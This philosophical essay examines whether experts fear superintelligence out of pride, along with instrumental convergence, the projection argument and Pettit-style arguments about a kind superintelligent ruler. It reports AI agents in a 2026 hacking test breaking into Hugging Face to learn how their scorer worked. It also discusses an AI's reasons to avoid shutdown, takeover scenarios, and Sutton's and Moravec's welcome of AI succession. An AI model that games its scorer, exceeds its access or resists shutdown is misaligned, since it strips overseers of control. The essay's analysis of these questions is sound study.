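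Hinton's other favourite comparison is with mothers and babies, the only example he knows of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. The baby gets its way because the mother can't bear to hear it cry. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts" and stop trying to dominate them. Otherwise he expected trouble, because a smart enough AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.

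Hinton has proposed that humanity take the role of a baby in its relationship with superintelligence, which someone who couldn't bear to be outranked would hardly do. He also has little patience with people who insist that humans are special. He told a podcast interviewer that we should have learned otherwise by now, since people once thought they were at the centre of the universe, and white people thought they were very special. What he said he hadn't come to terms with emotionally was what superintelligence could do to his children's future. He does worry that people could become irrelevant, and that those living on a basic income would lose the dignity they get from their jobs. But he mostly fears what a machine could do to people, and he would presumably fear that even if his pride weren't at stake.

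### People who welcome their successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected much the same future and seemed untroubled by it. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he predicted that robots would progress from reptile-like competence to human-like reasoning by 2030–2040 and then leave people behind. He wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. His earlier book *Mind Children* (1988) more bluntly describes a world where the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though he denied that this would be oblivion.

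Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), makes a more explicit case. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
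4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He thinks people can choose whether to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them, or see them as alien and be horrified. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

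The word "inevitable" is too strong. Researchers could perhaps have cloned a human by now, but as far as anyone knows nobody has, even without a world government to stop them. The fourth step is also doubtful, because plenty of brilliant people work for less brilliant ones. But the argument is very close to what the pessimists believe. Both Sutton, who is proud, and Hofstadter, who is horrified, expect more intelligent machines to push humans into the background. If horror made the prediction seem true, Sutton's agreement would be surprising. This is only weak evidence about Hofstadter, because two people can reach the same belief in different ways.

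Patel accepted all four steps but didn't feel much better about the result. He pointed out that a future generation of Nazis would also be humanity's offspring, and that people would rightly worry about handing power to them. Sutton answered that most people have very little influence over nation states or nuclear weapons anyway. He thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, so he is open to change, but he wants it to be voluntary. It is hard to see how the change could be both voluntary and inevitable, since people can't meaningfully agree to something they can't refuse.

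Sutton has also gone beyond predicting succession. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a 2023 event that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day.

Moravec and Sutton may not mind ranking below machines because they think of them as offspring. Parents are usually delighted when their children outdo them, partly because the children's success reflects well on them. But Günther Anders objected that only a machine's makers can take this kind of pride in it. Moravec and Sutton are among the makers, but an accountant surpassed by the same machine would have less reason to feel like its parent.

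### What surveys of experts have measured

Famous experts are a poor guide to experts in general, because journalists seek out people with strong feelings. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people might not be able to control. Those who saw it as an agent considered AI safety more important.

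Field also asked whether the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these ideas. Even so, 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

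In this survey, concern was associated with a particular view of AI and with knowledge of the arguments. The arguments may have persuaded people, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry could have come first.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. An essay in New Humanist cites its best-known result, a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment within the next 100 years. Other respondents were asked how likely this outcome was as a result of human inability to control AI, with no time limit, and their median was 10%. A third version of the question left out both the time limit and the cause, and the median was only 5%. An outcome can't be more likely from one specific cause than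 from any cause, so the researchers' answers depended a good deal on the wording.

Neither survey measured whether researchers felt hurt by the prospect of losing status to AI. AI Impacts asked how concerned they were about several scenarios, including one in which people struggle to find meaning once machines do nearly all the work. That scenario is about being unneeded rather than outranked, and researchers can worry about it on other people's behalf. The surveys therefore can't show whether experts who hate the idea of coming second to AI also give higher estimates of the danger.

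Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the experts do a self-affirmation exercise, to make them less defensive, before everyone gives their estimates. If those who did the exercise gave lower estimates than the others, hurt pride was probably inflating the estimates. If they gave higher ones, pride was probably making experts less worried. The second result seems at least as likely, given how the intellectuals Turing knew reacted to the subject.

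### The projection argument

People who think machines won't seek power often explain the fear of machine rule as projection, meaning that people ascribe their own rivalry to the machine. The argument has several versions, which have roughly this form in common:

1. Humans want to dominate each other because evolution favoured that wish in a social species.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and it doesn't bring the goal of domination with it.
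3. AI systems didn't evolve in competition with rivals, so they won't want to dominate unless someone builds that in.
4. Many people nevertheless expect a superintelligence to want to rule.
5. Their expectation therefore reflects human psychology, and it gives no reason to think that machines will try to rule.

The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2015 that stories of an AI takeover project the psychology of alpha males onto the concept of intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued, on evolutionary grounds, that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.

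The writer Ted Chiang made a political version of the argument in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He thought that technology executives who imagine a superintelligence pursuing one goal and ignoring the damage were describing how they run their own companies. This version is less reassuring than Pinker's, because the machines might well turn out ruthless if ruthless companies build them and decide what to reward them for.

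The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad goes furthest. In a short post, *Lemoine Syndrome*, he says that AI doesn't feel, want or fear anything, and that people who expect it to resist being unplugged are misapplying an evolved habit of inferring what others think and feel. He adds that Nobel laureates are as prone to this as anyone else, and though he doesn't name Hinton, he probably means him. The post's title presumably refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

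Some academics do seem to be projecting. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevailed. One paper defined intelligent machines as sentient ones. Another expected AI to develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality, which attributes a human motive to a machine. But the review left out books and online essays, where many people who worry about AI have made their most careful arguments, so it doesn't show that all the arguments are bad.

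The second step of the projection argument seems right, but the third is weaker than it was in 2015. Today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about people trying to get ahead of others, and a system could pick up some of that behaviour without having evolved. The bigger problem is that the argument concludes that machines won't seek control, but doesn't show that only a wish to dominate could lead them to seek it.

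### Seeking control without wanting rank

The standard reply is that a machine could seek control because control is useful. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) summarises this argument, which comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), before criticising it. Whatever a superintelligence was trying to do, it could probably do more of it with more resources. Humans use a lot of resources and might also interfere, so a superintelligence could have a reason to push them aside without hating them, just as someone can spray the ants on a kitchen worktop without hating ants.

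Bostrom and Pinker agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is nearly the second step of the projection argument. Pinker takes this to mean that intelligent machines needn't want to conquer anyone, while Bostrom takes it to mean that they needn't care about people either. They disagree mainly about whether power would help a machine achieve most of the goals it might have.

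A system could have reason to avoid being switched off without fearing death or wanting to outrank anyone. Suppose it will end up with one outcome if people switch it off, but can choose among nine others if it stays on. Suppose also that we know nothing about its goal, so each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best fulfils it. Staying on then has a nine in ten chance of being the better choice. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021 for certain simplified decision problems.

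The critics' most obvious answer is that developers don't pick goals at random. In a 2019 online debate, LeCun argued that someone would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards. If training reliably makes a system stop when people tell it to, it doesn't matter that nine out of ten random goals would favour carrying on. The main dispute is whether training can do this reliably. Hinton says we don't know whether we can build AIs that don't want to take over.

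Even random goals may not lead to as much power-seeking as Bostrom suggests. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory and found that a rational agent with random desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep more options open and preserve its current desires. He found no such bias towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that these biases only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

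Agar accepts that a superintelligence determined to kill everyone would be very hard to stop, but he points out that this doesn't make such a machine likely. He thinks Bostrom's examples support only the claim that it would be hard to stop. He also expected AI systems to become capable agents gradually, which would let developers correct dangerous ones while they were still clumsy. His example of a clumsy agent was IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there.

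AI agents now routinely plan trips, so Agar's example is out of date, but his argument holds up better. AI systems did gain the ability to act in stages, and developers have had the chance to watch them misbehave before anyone has built a superintelligence. His optimism depends on developers using that time well.

Safety depends on which actions a system selects, so it wouldn't help much for Harnad to reply that a machine wants nothing at all. A chess program defends its king without wanting anything in the human sense, and its opponent would still be unwise to ignore the threat of checkmate.

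The reply shows that a machine could seek control without wanting rank, though it doesn't show that any will. The projection argument therefore doesn't prove that machines won't seek control. Most of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, though some may have known the idea under another name.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI hacking test, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without permission. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

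If METR is right, the agents exceeded their authority without showing any interest in outranking or ruling people. They had a narrow task, and information about the scoring would have been useful for it. This fits both the idea that ordinary goals can lead a system to overstep its limits and the claim that machines don't share the human wish to dominate. But it counts against inferring from that claim that machines will stay within the limits people set.

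The incident is much weaker evidence about whether machines will try to take control of society. Breaking into a computer system to find out about a test is very different from seeking lasting power over people. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they were already looking for ways into computer systems. An agent that answers customers' emails might never do anything similar. We can also learn little from a single incident about how often such things happen.

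METR's conclusion about the agents' motives is also an inference from what they did and wrote. People can misread such evidence even when it comes from other people, and Harnad would say that speaking of motives at all already assumes too much. These doubts mostly affect how we explain the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened whatever was going on inside the agents.

LeCun's side can reasonably say that the incident happened because people gave the agents a badly designed test and poor containment, and that better engineering would prevent it. Perhaps it would, but then safety depends on the engineering, and the fact that AI systems didn't evolve as rivals of humans provides very little protection.

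### When a belief's origin matters

Even if researchers found that hurt pride causes many experts' fear of AI, concluding from this that AI is safe would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim only by where the belief in it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves. Similarly, even if Hinton had got all his ideas about AI from *The Terminator*, staying on would still be the better choice for nine of the ten goals in the calculation above.

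The origin of a judgement does matter when people rely on it because they can't check the reasons for it. A thermometer stuck at 30 degrees may be correct on a hot day, but you can't learn the temperature from it, because it would read 30 in a blizzard too. Similarly, an expert's warning isn't evidence of danger if the expert would have given it whether or not there was any.

Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose 100 possible worlds look the same to an outsider, and AI is on course to escape human control in 10 of them. The outsider therefore starts with a 10% estimate of the danger, and then hears an expert's warning.

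| Expert | Warns in the 10 dangerous worlds | Warns in the 90 safe worlds | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| Panics easily | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| Hates to admit the danger | 5 | 4.5 | 53% |

The careful expert's warning raises the estimate to 25%, because 9 of the 36 worlds with a warning are dangerous. The warning from the expert who panics easily leaves it at 10%, so someone who discovers that an expert is panicking has a reason to ignore the warning but no new reason to feel safe. The reluctant expert's warning is the most informative, even though this expert misses half the dangers. If pride mostly makes experts deny that machines could surpass them, a proud expert who gives a warning is more like the reluctant expert than the one who panics easily.

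By this standard, feelings matter more for some of Hinton's claims than for others. He says his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity is "just gut". Nobody can check a gut feeling, so it is fair to ask what might have influenced it. But he gives an argument for his claim that AI agents will develop subgoals such as survival, and critics can look for flaws in that argument without knowing anything about him. LeCun's claims differ in the same way. He gives arguments about how people will build AI, but his estimate that catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid strike, as reported by New Humanist, doesn't follow from them.

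The projection argument combines a diagnosis of the people who are afraid with claims about machines. The claims are that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that AI systems never had to compete as our ancestors did. They are relevant to the danger whether or not anyone is afraid. The diagnosis matters mainly for people who have a strong hunch that machines will rule but no argument for it. Similarly, Cave's history of intelligence as a claim to rule could explain why the hunch feels so obvious, and someone who learns this should trust the hunch less.

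### Pride, money and rivalry

People who look for hidden motives behind warnings about AI should also look for them behind reassurance. Hinton does this with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He says Altman used to suggest that AI would probably kill everyone and now says there is no need to worry too much. Hinton suspects money explains the change. When his interviewer asked whether the motive was really power, he settled for a combination of the two. He was guessing, and he had said earlier in the interview that he doesn't know Altman.

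The New Humanist essay describes heads of AI companies who seem to believe that their own superintelligence would save humanity and that their rivals' would destroy it. Elon Musk, for example, warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and now says that people can trust his own company to develop superintelligence. These beliefs can't all be true, so at least some of them probably come more from rivalry than from evidence.

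Sutton has interests too. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reports that he considers the concerns about AI overblown and that he works for Keen Technologies, an AI company. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he has since co-founded another, Oak Lab. Strict limits on AI research could hurt both companies. He has also spent his career on the technology he now calls the next big step in the development of the universe, which probably affects how he feels about it.

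Warnings can also bring in money. Organisations that study catastrophic risk need donors, and an AI company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Nearly everyone in the debate has a motive, so pointing one out settles very little.

| Who | View | Motive that could favour it | Reason to doubt that the motive explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
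| Hofstadter | Machines will soon eclipse humanity | Hurt pride | Pride would more naturally favour denial |
| Hinton | AI might wipe out humanity | Attention; fear for his family | The warning spoils his pride in his life's work |
| Sutton | AI succession is inevitable, and people should welcome it | Pride in his field; a stake in an AI company | He gives an argument that others can check |
| LeCun | People will build AI that obeys them | Pride in his field; many years at Meta, which builds AI | He publicly criticised the kind of AI that Meta was spending billions on |
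| Heads of AI companies | Our AI is safer than our rivals' | Money, power and rivalry | Some have called for a slowdown that could cost them sales |

None of the reasons in the last column is decisive. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has said that the dangers make his life's work less satisfying, so he has given something up by warning about them. But the warnings have also made him far better known to the public than his research did. Anyone can examine Sutton's argument, but that doesn't rule out bias, since many people who start with the conclusion they want also publish their arguments.

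It is more useful to ask whether a person has ever changed their mind in a direction they disliked. Hofstadter did in 2023, when he gave up a belief about the human mind that he had held for most of his career, a change he found traumatic. That makes him more credible when he says AI's progress surprised him, but it doesn't make him better at predicting what AI will do next.

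## Would rule by a kind superintelligence still be bad?

If freedom means having no master, people would lose their freedom even under a kind superintelligence. Philosophers disagree about how much that loss matters compared with the benefits such a ruler could provide. It is much harder to show that people lose anything they have a claim to when a machine is cleverer than they are but does not rule them.

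Suppose the experts who warn that AI is dangerous are wrong, and a superintelligence takes charge and treats everyone well. Many people would probably still dislike being ruled by it, but their dislike could be mistaken. To show that its rule would be bad, we need an argument about what they would have lost.

### A slave with a kind master

The best-known argument draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who helped revive an ancient Roman idea of freedom. Philosophers call the idea republican, a label unrelated to the American party. Pettit explained in an interview with Persuasion that the Romans thought a free person was someone without a boss. Their example was a slave who is unfree even though his master is gentle and kind.

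Suppose the master never gives this slave an order. The slave works at what he likes, lives where he likes and says what he thinks. If freedom is just the absence of interference, he is completely free, which seems absurd. Pettit argues that the slave is unfree because he does all this only with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow.

Pettit calls the master's power domination. In his 1997 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person subject to it has no control over it, whether or not it is cruel or foolish. A court that fines a driver interferes with her, but she has some control because she can appeal and can vote for people who promise to change the law. The kind master dominates his slave even while leaving him alone,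 because he could interfere and the slave has no control over whether he does.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) limits the idea so that it doesn't make every trivial power objectionable. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs. People need only enough protection to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Pettit calls the "eyeball test". He gives the example of an employer who lets employees speak freely at election time but could fire them for their political opinions, so they still depend on the employer's goodwill.

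On this account, domination depends on power, not on how anyone feels. People who find out only afterwards that they lived under another person's power can correctly conclude that they weren't fully free, while someone terrified of a harmless neighbour may be perfectly free. In Tegmark's Protector God scenario, a hidden AI lets people feel in charge, but Pettit's theory implies that they are unfree.

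Part of the slave's problem is simply that masters can change their minds. If a kind ruler had a 1% chance of turning harmful each year, the chance of it happening within 70 years would be about 50%. Pettit agrees that people should worry about such odds, but he thinks they also have grounds to object to the power itself, however unlikely the master is to use it.

Other philosophers doubt that this second complaint exists. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) discusses a challenge from Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who ask whether the ordinary idea of freedom from interference explains the same harms equally well. A slave who has to keep his master in a good mood, for example, isn't really free to insult him.

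The best test of whether kind rule would still be bad is a ruler that is certain to stay kind and doesn't mind insults. Some people will think its subjects have lost nothing, while others will think it still matters that they have no say in how it rules. Much of the dispute about friendly AI is over this disagreement.

### Sparrow's argument about pets

Minsky reportedly thought that people would be lucky if computers kept them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. His argument has five steps:

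1. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices, and humans couldn't stop it.
2. Nothing would force it to respect human interests, even if it happened to care about them.
3. This kind of power is domination, even if the superintelligence never uses it.
4. People who live under domination are not free.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would leave humans unfree.

A dog may have the run of the house, but only as long as its owner allows it. Sparrow thinks people ruled by a kind superintelligence would be in the same position, so they would try to please it and find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

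Sparrow considers several ways a superintelligence might rule without taking away people's freedom. If it interfered only when this was in people's interests, it would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. A more promising idea is an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but thinks a ruler must do more than listen. Power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", so a government must be unable to carry on if it fails to convince its citizens. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

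Or the builders might guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people. Sparrow replies that it still *could* harm them if it wanted to. Only a machine unable to act against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He also wonders whether something with such limits would be a genuine agent. And if its idea of human interests were fixed and wrong, nobody could correct it.

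Sparrow's answer to this last proposal is probably the weakest part of his case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit holds that self-restraint doesn't normally reduce domination, but he makes an exception for internal obstacles as disabling as a deep-seated neurosis. An AI whose design prevented it from forming hostile wishes might qualify. Sparrow more or less accepts this, but engineers would still have to know that the machine couldn't want to harm people, which is much harder than observing that it hasn't wanted to so far.

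Sparrow concludes that research on making AI friendly is a distraction, and that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all. He accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, but insists that this would be a threat rather than a promise. He has no firm opinion on whether superintelligence is likely.

His conclusions go further than his argument supports. A reason not to build an unstoppable ruler isn't a reason to stop work on software that reads X-rays, unless that work leads to such a ruler. The argument also doesn't show that trying to make a superintelligence friendly is a distraction. If some company might build one whatever philosophers think, it matters enormously whether it is kind or hostile, even if people would be unfree either way.

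### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to want God not to exist. Luck assumes only that God is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, and could intervene in the world but might never do so.

Sparrow's points then apply to God about as well as they apply to the AI:

- God's goodness wouldn't give people any control over what God did.
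- God might consult people, but they couldn't overthrow God.
- God can't have evil desires, and few people conclude from this that God isn't an agent.
- Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

Anyone who would be glad to learn that a good God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be completely free. In Luck's view, they should want to be "optimally" free, which means as free as they can be while someone still stops them when that is the right thing to do.

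He supports this with a story about two futures. In both, humans use a friendly AI to transform themselves, become decadent, and decide to attack other civilisations in the galaxy to protect their luxuries. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other intelligent life. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future is obviously better, even though its AI dominates humanity.

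The story shows that a power humans can't check might be worth having if humans are the danger. It doesn't quite show that something else should take priority over freedom, because the aliens' freedom counts too, and someone who cared only about reducing domination could also prefer the second future.

Luck also compares the AI to a parent, drawing on Anca Gheaus's argument that children can't have proper care and closeness with their parents without some domination. He claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. But children grow up, and a court can remove them from a bad parent. A superintelligence would stay in charge for its subjects' whole lives, and no court could intervene.

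The comparison with God works well for power but less well for trust. Luck defines God as good, so nobody has to check. Engineers would have to infer an AI's goodness from tests, and they could be wrong. A fairly small number of people would also decide to build a superintelligence that everyone else had to live under, whereas nobody decides whether God exists. And some believers accept God's authority because God made them, a reason that doesn't apply to an AI made by people.

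A few philosophers would accept the conclusion that Luck finds surprising. In *The Last Word* (1997), Thomas Nagel wrote that he hopes there is no God and doesn't want the universe to be like that. Luck's argument doesn't challenge someone like Nagel, though it does challenge the many people who would welcome a good God but not a good machine.

Sparrow doesn't seem to have answered Luck in print. The abstract of a talk by Sparrow, posted in February 2024 (Meckien, 2024, *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*), repeats his original argument and doesn't mention Luck's reply. Their positions may be closer than their titles suggest. Sparrow admits that the bargain might sometimes be worth making, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to make it with.

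### People already live under powers they can't check

If the mere power to interfere is domination, everyone may already live under it. A lecture hall full of students could throw their professor out if they all decided to, so perhaps they dominate the professor. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this problem is fatal to Pettit's account, because citizens need enough collective power to resist their government, and that power also lets them dominate any individual.

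Pettit has answered this objection several times, including in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, a direct reply to Simpson written with Frank Lovett. In the 2026 paper, he distinguishes an agent that exists and can interfere from a group that could interfere only if it formed. The professor faces only a possible group, because no student has reason to expect the others to join in. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet is worse off, because each of the diners and staff can count on the others' support in throwing him out, even though they have never met to discuss him.

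A superintelligence in charge of a society would be a single agent that already had power and knew it, so it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. The standard republican reply therefore works better for a superintelligence than it does for crowds.

Some existing powers are harder to dismiss. An American president can order the launch of nuclear weapons on their own authority, and a farmer in Zambia has no say in electing that president. Millions of people live under dictators. On Pettit's view they are already unfree, and a kind superintelligence might free them from these human masters while becoming their new master. According to Luck, Pettit once speculated that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he had in mind.

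A slave is still owned even if his owner protects him from everyone else. But people who would live under unchecked power anyway may reasonably prefer a kind master to several dangerous ones. Sparrow's argument is most persuasive to people in well-run democracies, who have the most freedom to lose.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason to think a machine ruler would differ from all of these powers. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Parliaments can let a central bank set interest rates because they can monitor it, judge its results and take the power back. A superintelligence could reverse this relationship, because it would understand the people supervising it far better than they understood it.

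Rost applies six tests of good government to a superintelligence with limited authority and finds that it fails four. He thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures by limiting what the machine may decide and making the arrangement robust. The other two look permanent. Citizens couldn't follow the machine's reasons or effectively contest the decisions of something that would always be more capable than they are.

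Knowing more than humans wouldn't give a superintelligence the right to rule them. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that someone who knows best is therefore entitled to be in charge. A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat, but has no right to order him to eat it.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which Rost also discusses, is more favorable to rule by a superintelligence. Raz thinks an authority can be legitimate if people who follow its directions do better at what they already have reason to do. They must be able to judge its record, but they don't have to understand its reasoning. Rost worries that people couldn't judge a superintelligence's record. This seems too pessimistic about simple things, since ordinary people can tell whether their children are alive and whether there is a war, but it seems right about decisions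 whose effects take a century to appear and about a ruler that controls most of what its subjects read.

### A ruler without a will

Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate. A storm, which has no will of its own, can destroy someone's house but cannot dominate them. If a superintelligence also has no will of its own, it might not be able to dominate anyone either.

This objection depends on what counts as an agent. In the 2026 paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varied circumstances, guided by how it represents its surroundings. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or feelings, and his examples are groups, such as a local council and a team of lifeguards. A superintelligence that ran a country would fit this definition more easily than most councils do. Pettit also says a dominating agent must be aware of its power. A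 machine with an accurate model of its own abilities would probably meet this condition too, unless awareness requires inner experience.

People can still object to a machine's rule even if the machine isn't an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms set the workload and cut the hours of anyone who falls behind, and where workers usually can't challenge the decisions. Some philosophers say that such a system can itself dominate people. Pettit and Lovett would look for the people behind it, such as the managers who installed it and could switch it off. If nobody can switch off a kind superintelligent ruler, there may be no such people left.

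### What would people get in return?

About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Sparrow says the benefits would have to be "spectacular" to justify giving up freedom, and saving tens of millions of lives a year would meet that standard. A parent whose child is dying could reasonably find the discussion of Roman slavery irrelevant.

People already trade freedom for safety and health. Soldiers follow orders, and patients in intensive care let strangers decide almost everything for them. But soldiers eventually go home, most patients hope to, and the players in Bales's basketball example can usually leave the team. If a superintelligence couldn't be overruled, nobody could take back its power, and its rule would also bind people who hadn't been born when others accepted it.

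The kind ruler also shouldn't get credit for benefits that an obedient superintelligence could provide. If a machine that follows orders can cure cancer, people don't need to give up their freedom for the cure. The kind ruler is better only where humans would give bad orders or refuse good advice, as in Luck's story. That advantage could still be large, since it might include preventing wars. So the case for a kind ruler depends heavily on how badly humans would use an obedient superintelligence. How to count any lost freedom in an estimate of AI risk is a separate problem.

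### Is there a right to come first?

People might also object to being less capable than a machine, even if it had no power over them, but it's hard to find an argument that they are entitled not to be surpassed.

The most relevant theory comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit summarises. Kolodny thinks that what is really wrong with slavery and caste is inferiority to another person, which he calls subordination. The word has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because it covers only relationships between individual human beings. In Kolodny's account, one person can be subordinate to another in three ways:

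- The other has power over them.
- The other has more power than they do in society generally.
- The other gets more respect or consideration for no good reason.

Superior ability isn't on the list. A surgeon doesn't make her neighbours her inferiors by being brilliant, but she would if she could order them about, or if the police ignored their complaints and always acted on hers.

It isn't clear that a machine could make anyone inferior in this sense. Kolodny thinks it would be a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body such as a state, and a superintelligence isn't a natural person either. But it might be closer to a natural person than a state is, especially if people talked to it every day. Kolodny also thinks that subordination requires the people involved to register it in some way, so the hidden Protector God wouldn't subordinate anyone. On Pettit's view, it would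 still dominate everyone.

The bare wish to come first is awkward because nobody can satisfy it without everyone else doing worse. A pianist may be miserable because a better pianist exists, but the better pianist hasn't wronged him. Luck is suspicious of the hope that there are no wise and benevolent aliens far more advanced than humans. If the aliens never interfered with anyone, this hope would amount to wanting the universe to contain less wisdom so that humans could have the most.

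An online essay, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, compares humanity's prospects with those of European aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but many prospered because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. The comparison helps separate rank from welfare. An aristocrat who became richer could still miss the deference he had lost, but we don't usually think anyone owed it to him.

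But the aristocrats ended up much better off than humans might. They became more nearly equal to other people, with property, lawyers and usually a vote. Humans who came second to a superintelligence would fall below equality, and their rights would depend on something far more capable than they were. A large gap in ability is therefore a legitimate worry, because it can easily become a gap in power.

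People may also care about contributing. A biologist who has spent thirty years looking for a cure could be sad that a machine found it over a weekend because she wanted her own work to make a difference, which needn't be vanity. If nobody ever switched the machine on, her work would matter just as much, so her interest in contributing would be safe. If she still minded that the machine existed, it's hard to see what claim she would have against it.

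People have a better claim to be taken into account than to be the cleverest. Pettit associates equal status with having "a voice worth hearing", which doesn't require superior intelligence. A kind ruler could give people excellent lives and still ignore their opinions. An indifferent superior whose actions affected people would ignore their interests too. If it affected nobody, people would have much less reason to think it owed them attention.

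### Why does the obedient machine obey?

The argument from domination clearly applies to the kind ruler. It may also apply to the superior machine that obeys, depending on why the machine follows orders.

A superintelligence that obeys because people can correct it and switch it off doesn't dominate them, however clever it is. But if it obeys only because it wants to, people are in the position of a slave with a generous master. They get their way every day, but only because the machine lets them. Sparrow assumes that any superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit it, so on his view every obedient superintelligence is of this second kind. The two kinds might behave identically for decades, and the people giving the orders might not know which one they had.

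| Complaint | Kind ruler | Machine that chooses to obey | Machine people can correct and switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has power that nobody can check | Yes | Yes | No |
| It decides for reasons people can't follow | Often | Its advice may have the same problem | Its advice may have the same problem, but people can reject it |
| Whoever gives it orders could dominate everyone else | No, because it overrules them too | Yes | Yes |
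| People get worse at running their own lives | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Humans come second in ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third complaint should most worry people who would be content with an obedient machine. A government with an obedient superintelligence might need no human soldiers or tax collectors, so their refusal to cooperate would matter little. Its citizens would lose what Sparrow calls the ultimate check on its power, and other humans would dominate them through the machine. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that some fairly innocent-looking AI systems already dominate citizens, because basic liberties increasingly depend on those systems.

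An obedient machine could also weaken people's autonomy without dominating anyone. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, study people's ability to govern their own actions within a particular area of skill. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis every time is free to disagree, but after ten years she may no longer know enough to do so. But Jain, in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, points out that AI can also help people pursue more meaningful goals and make choices that are more truly their own. Someone who needs a carer to read their letters might become much more independent with a machine that reads them aloud.

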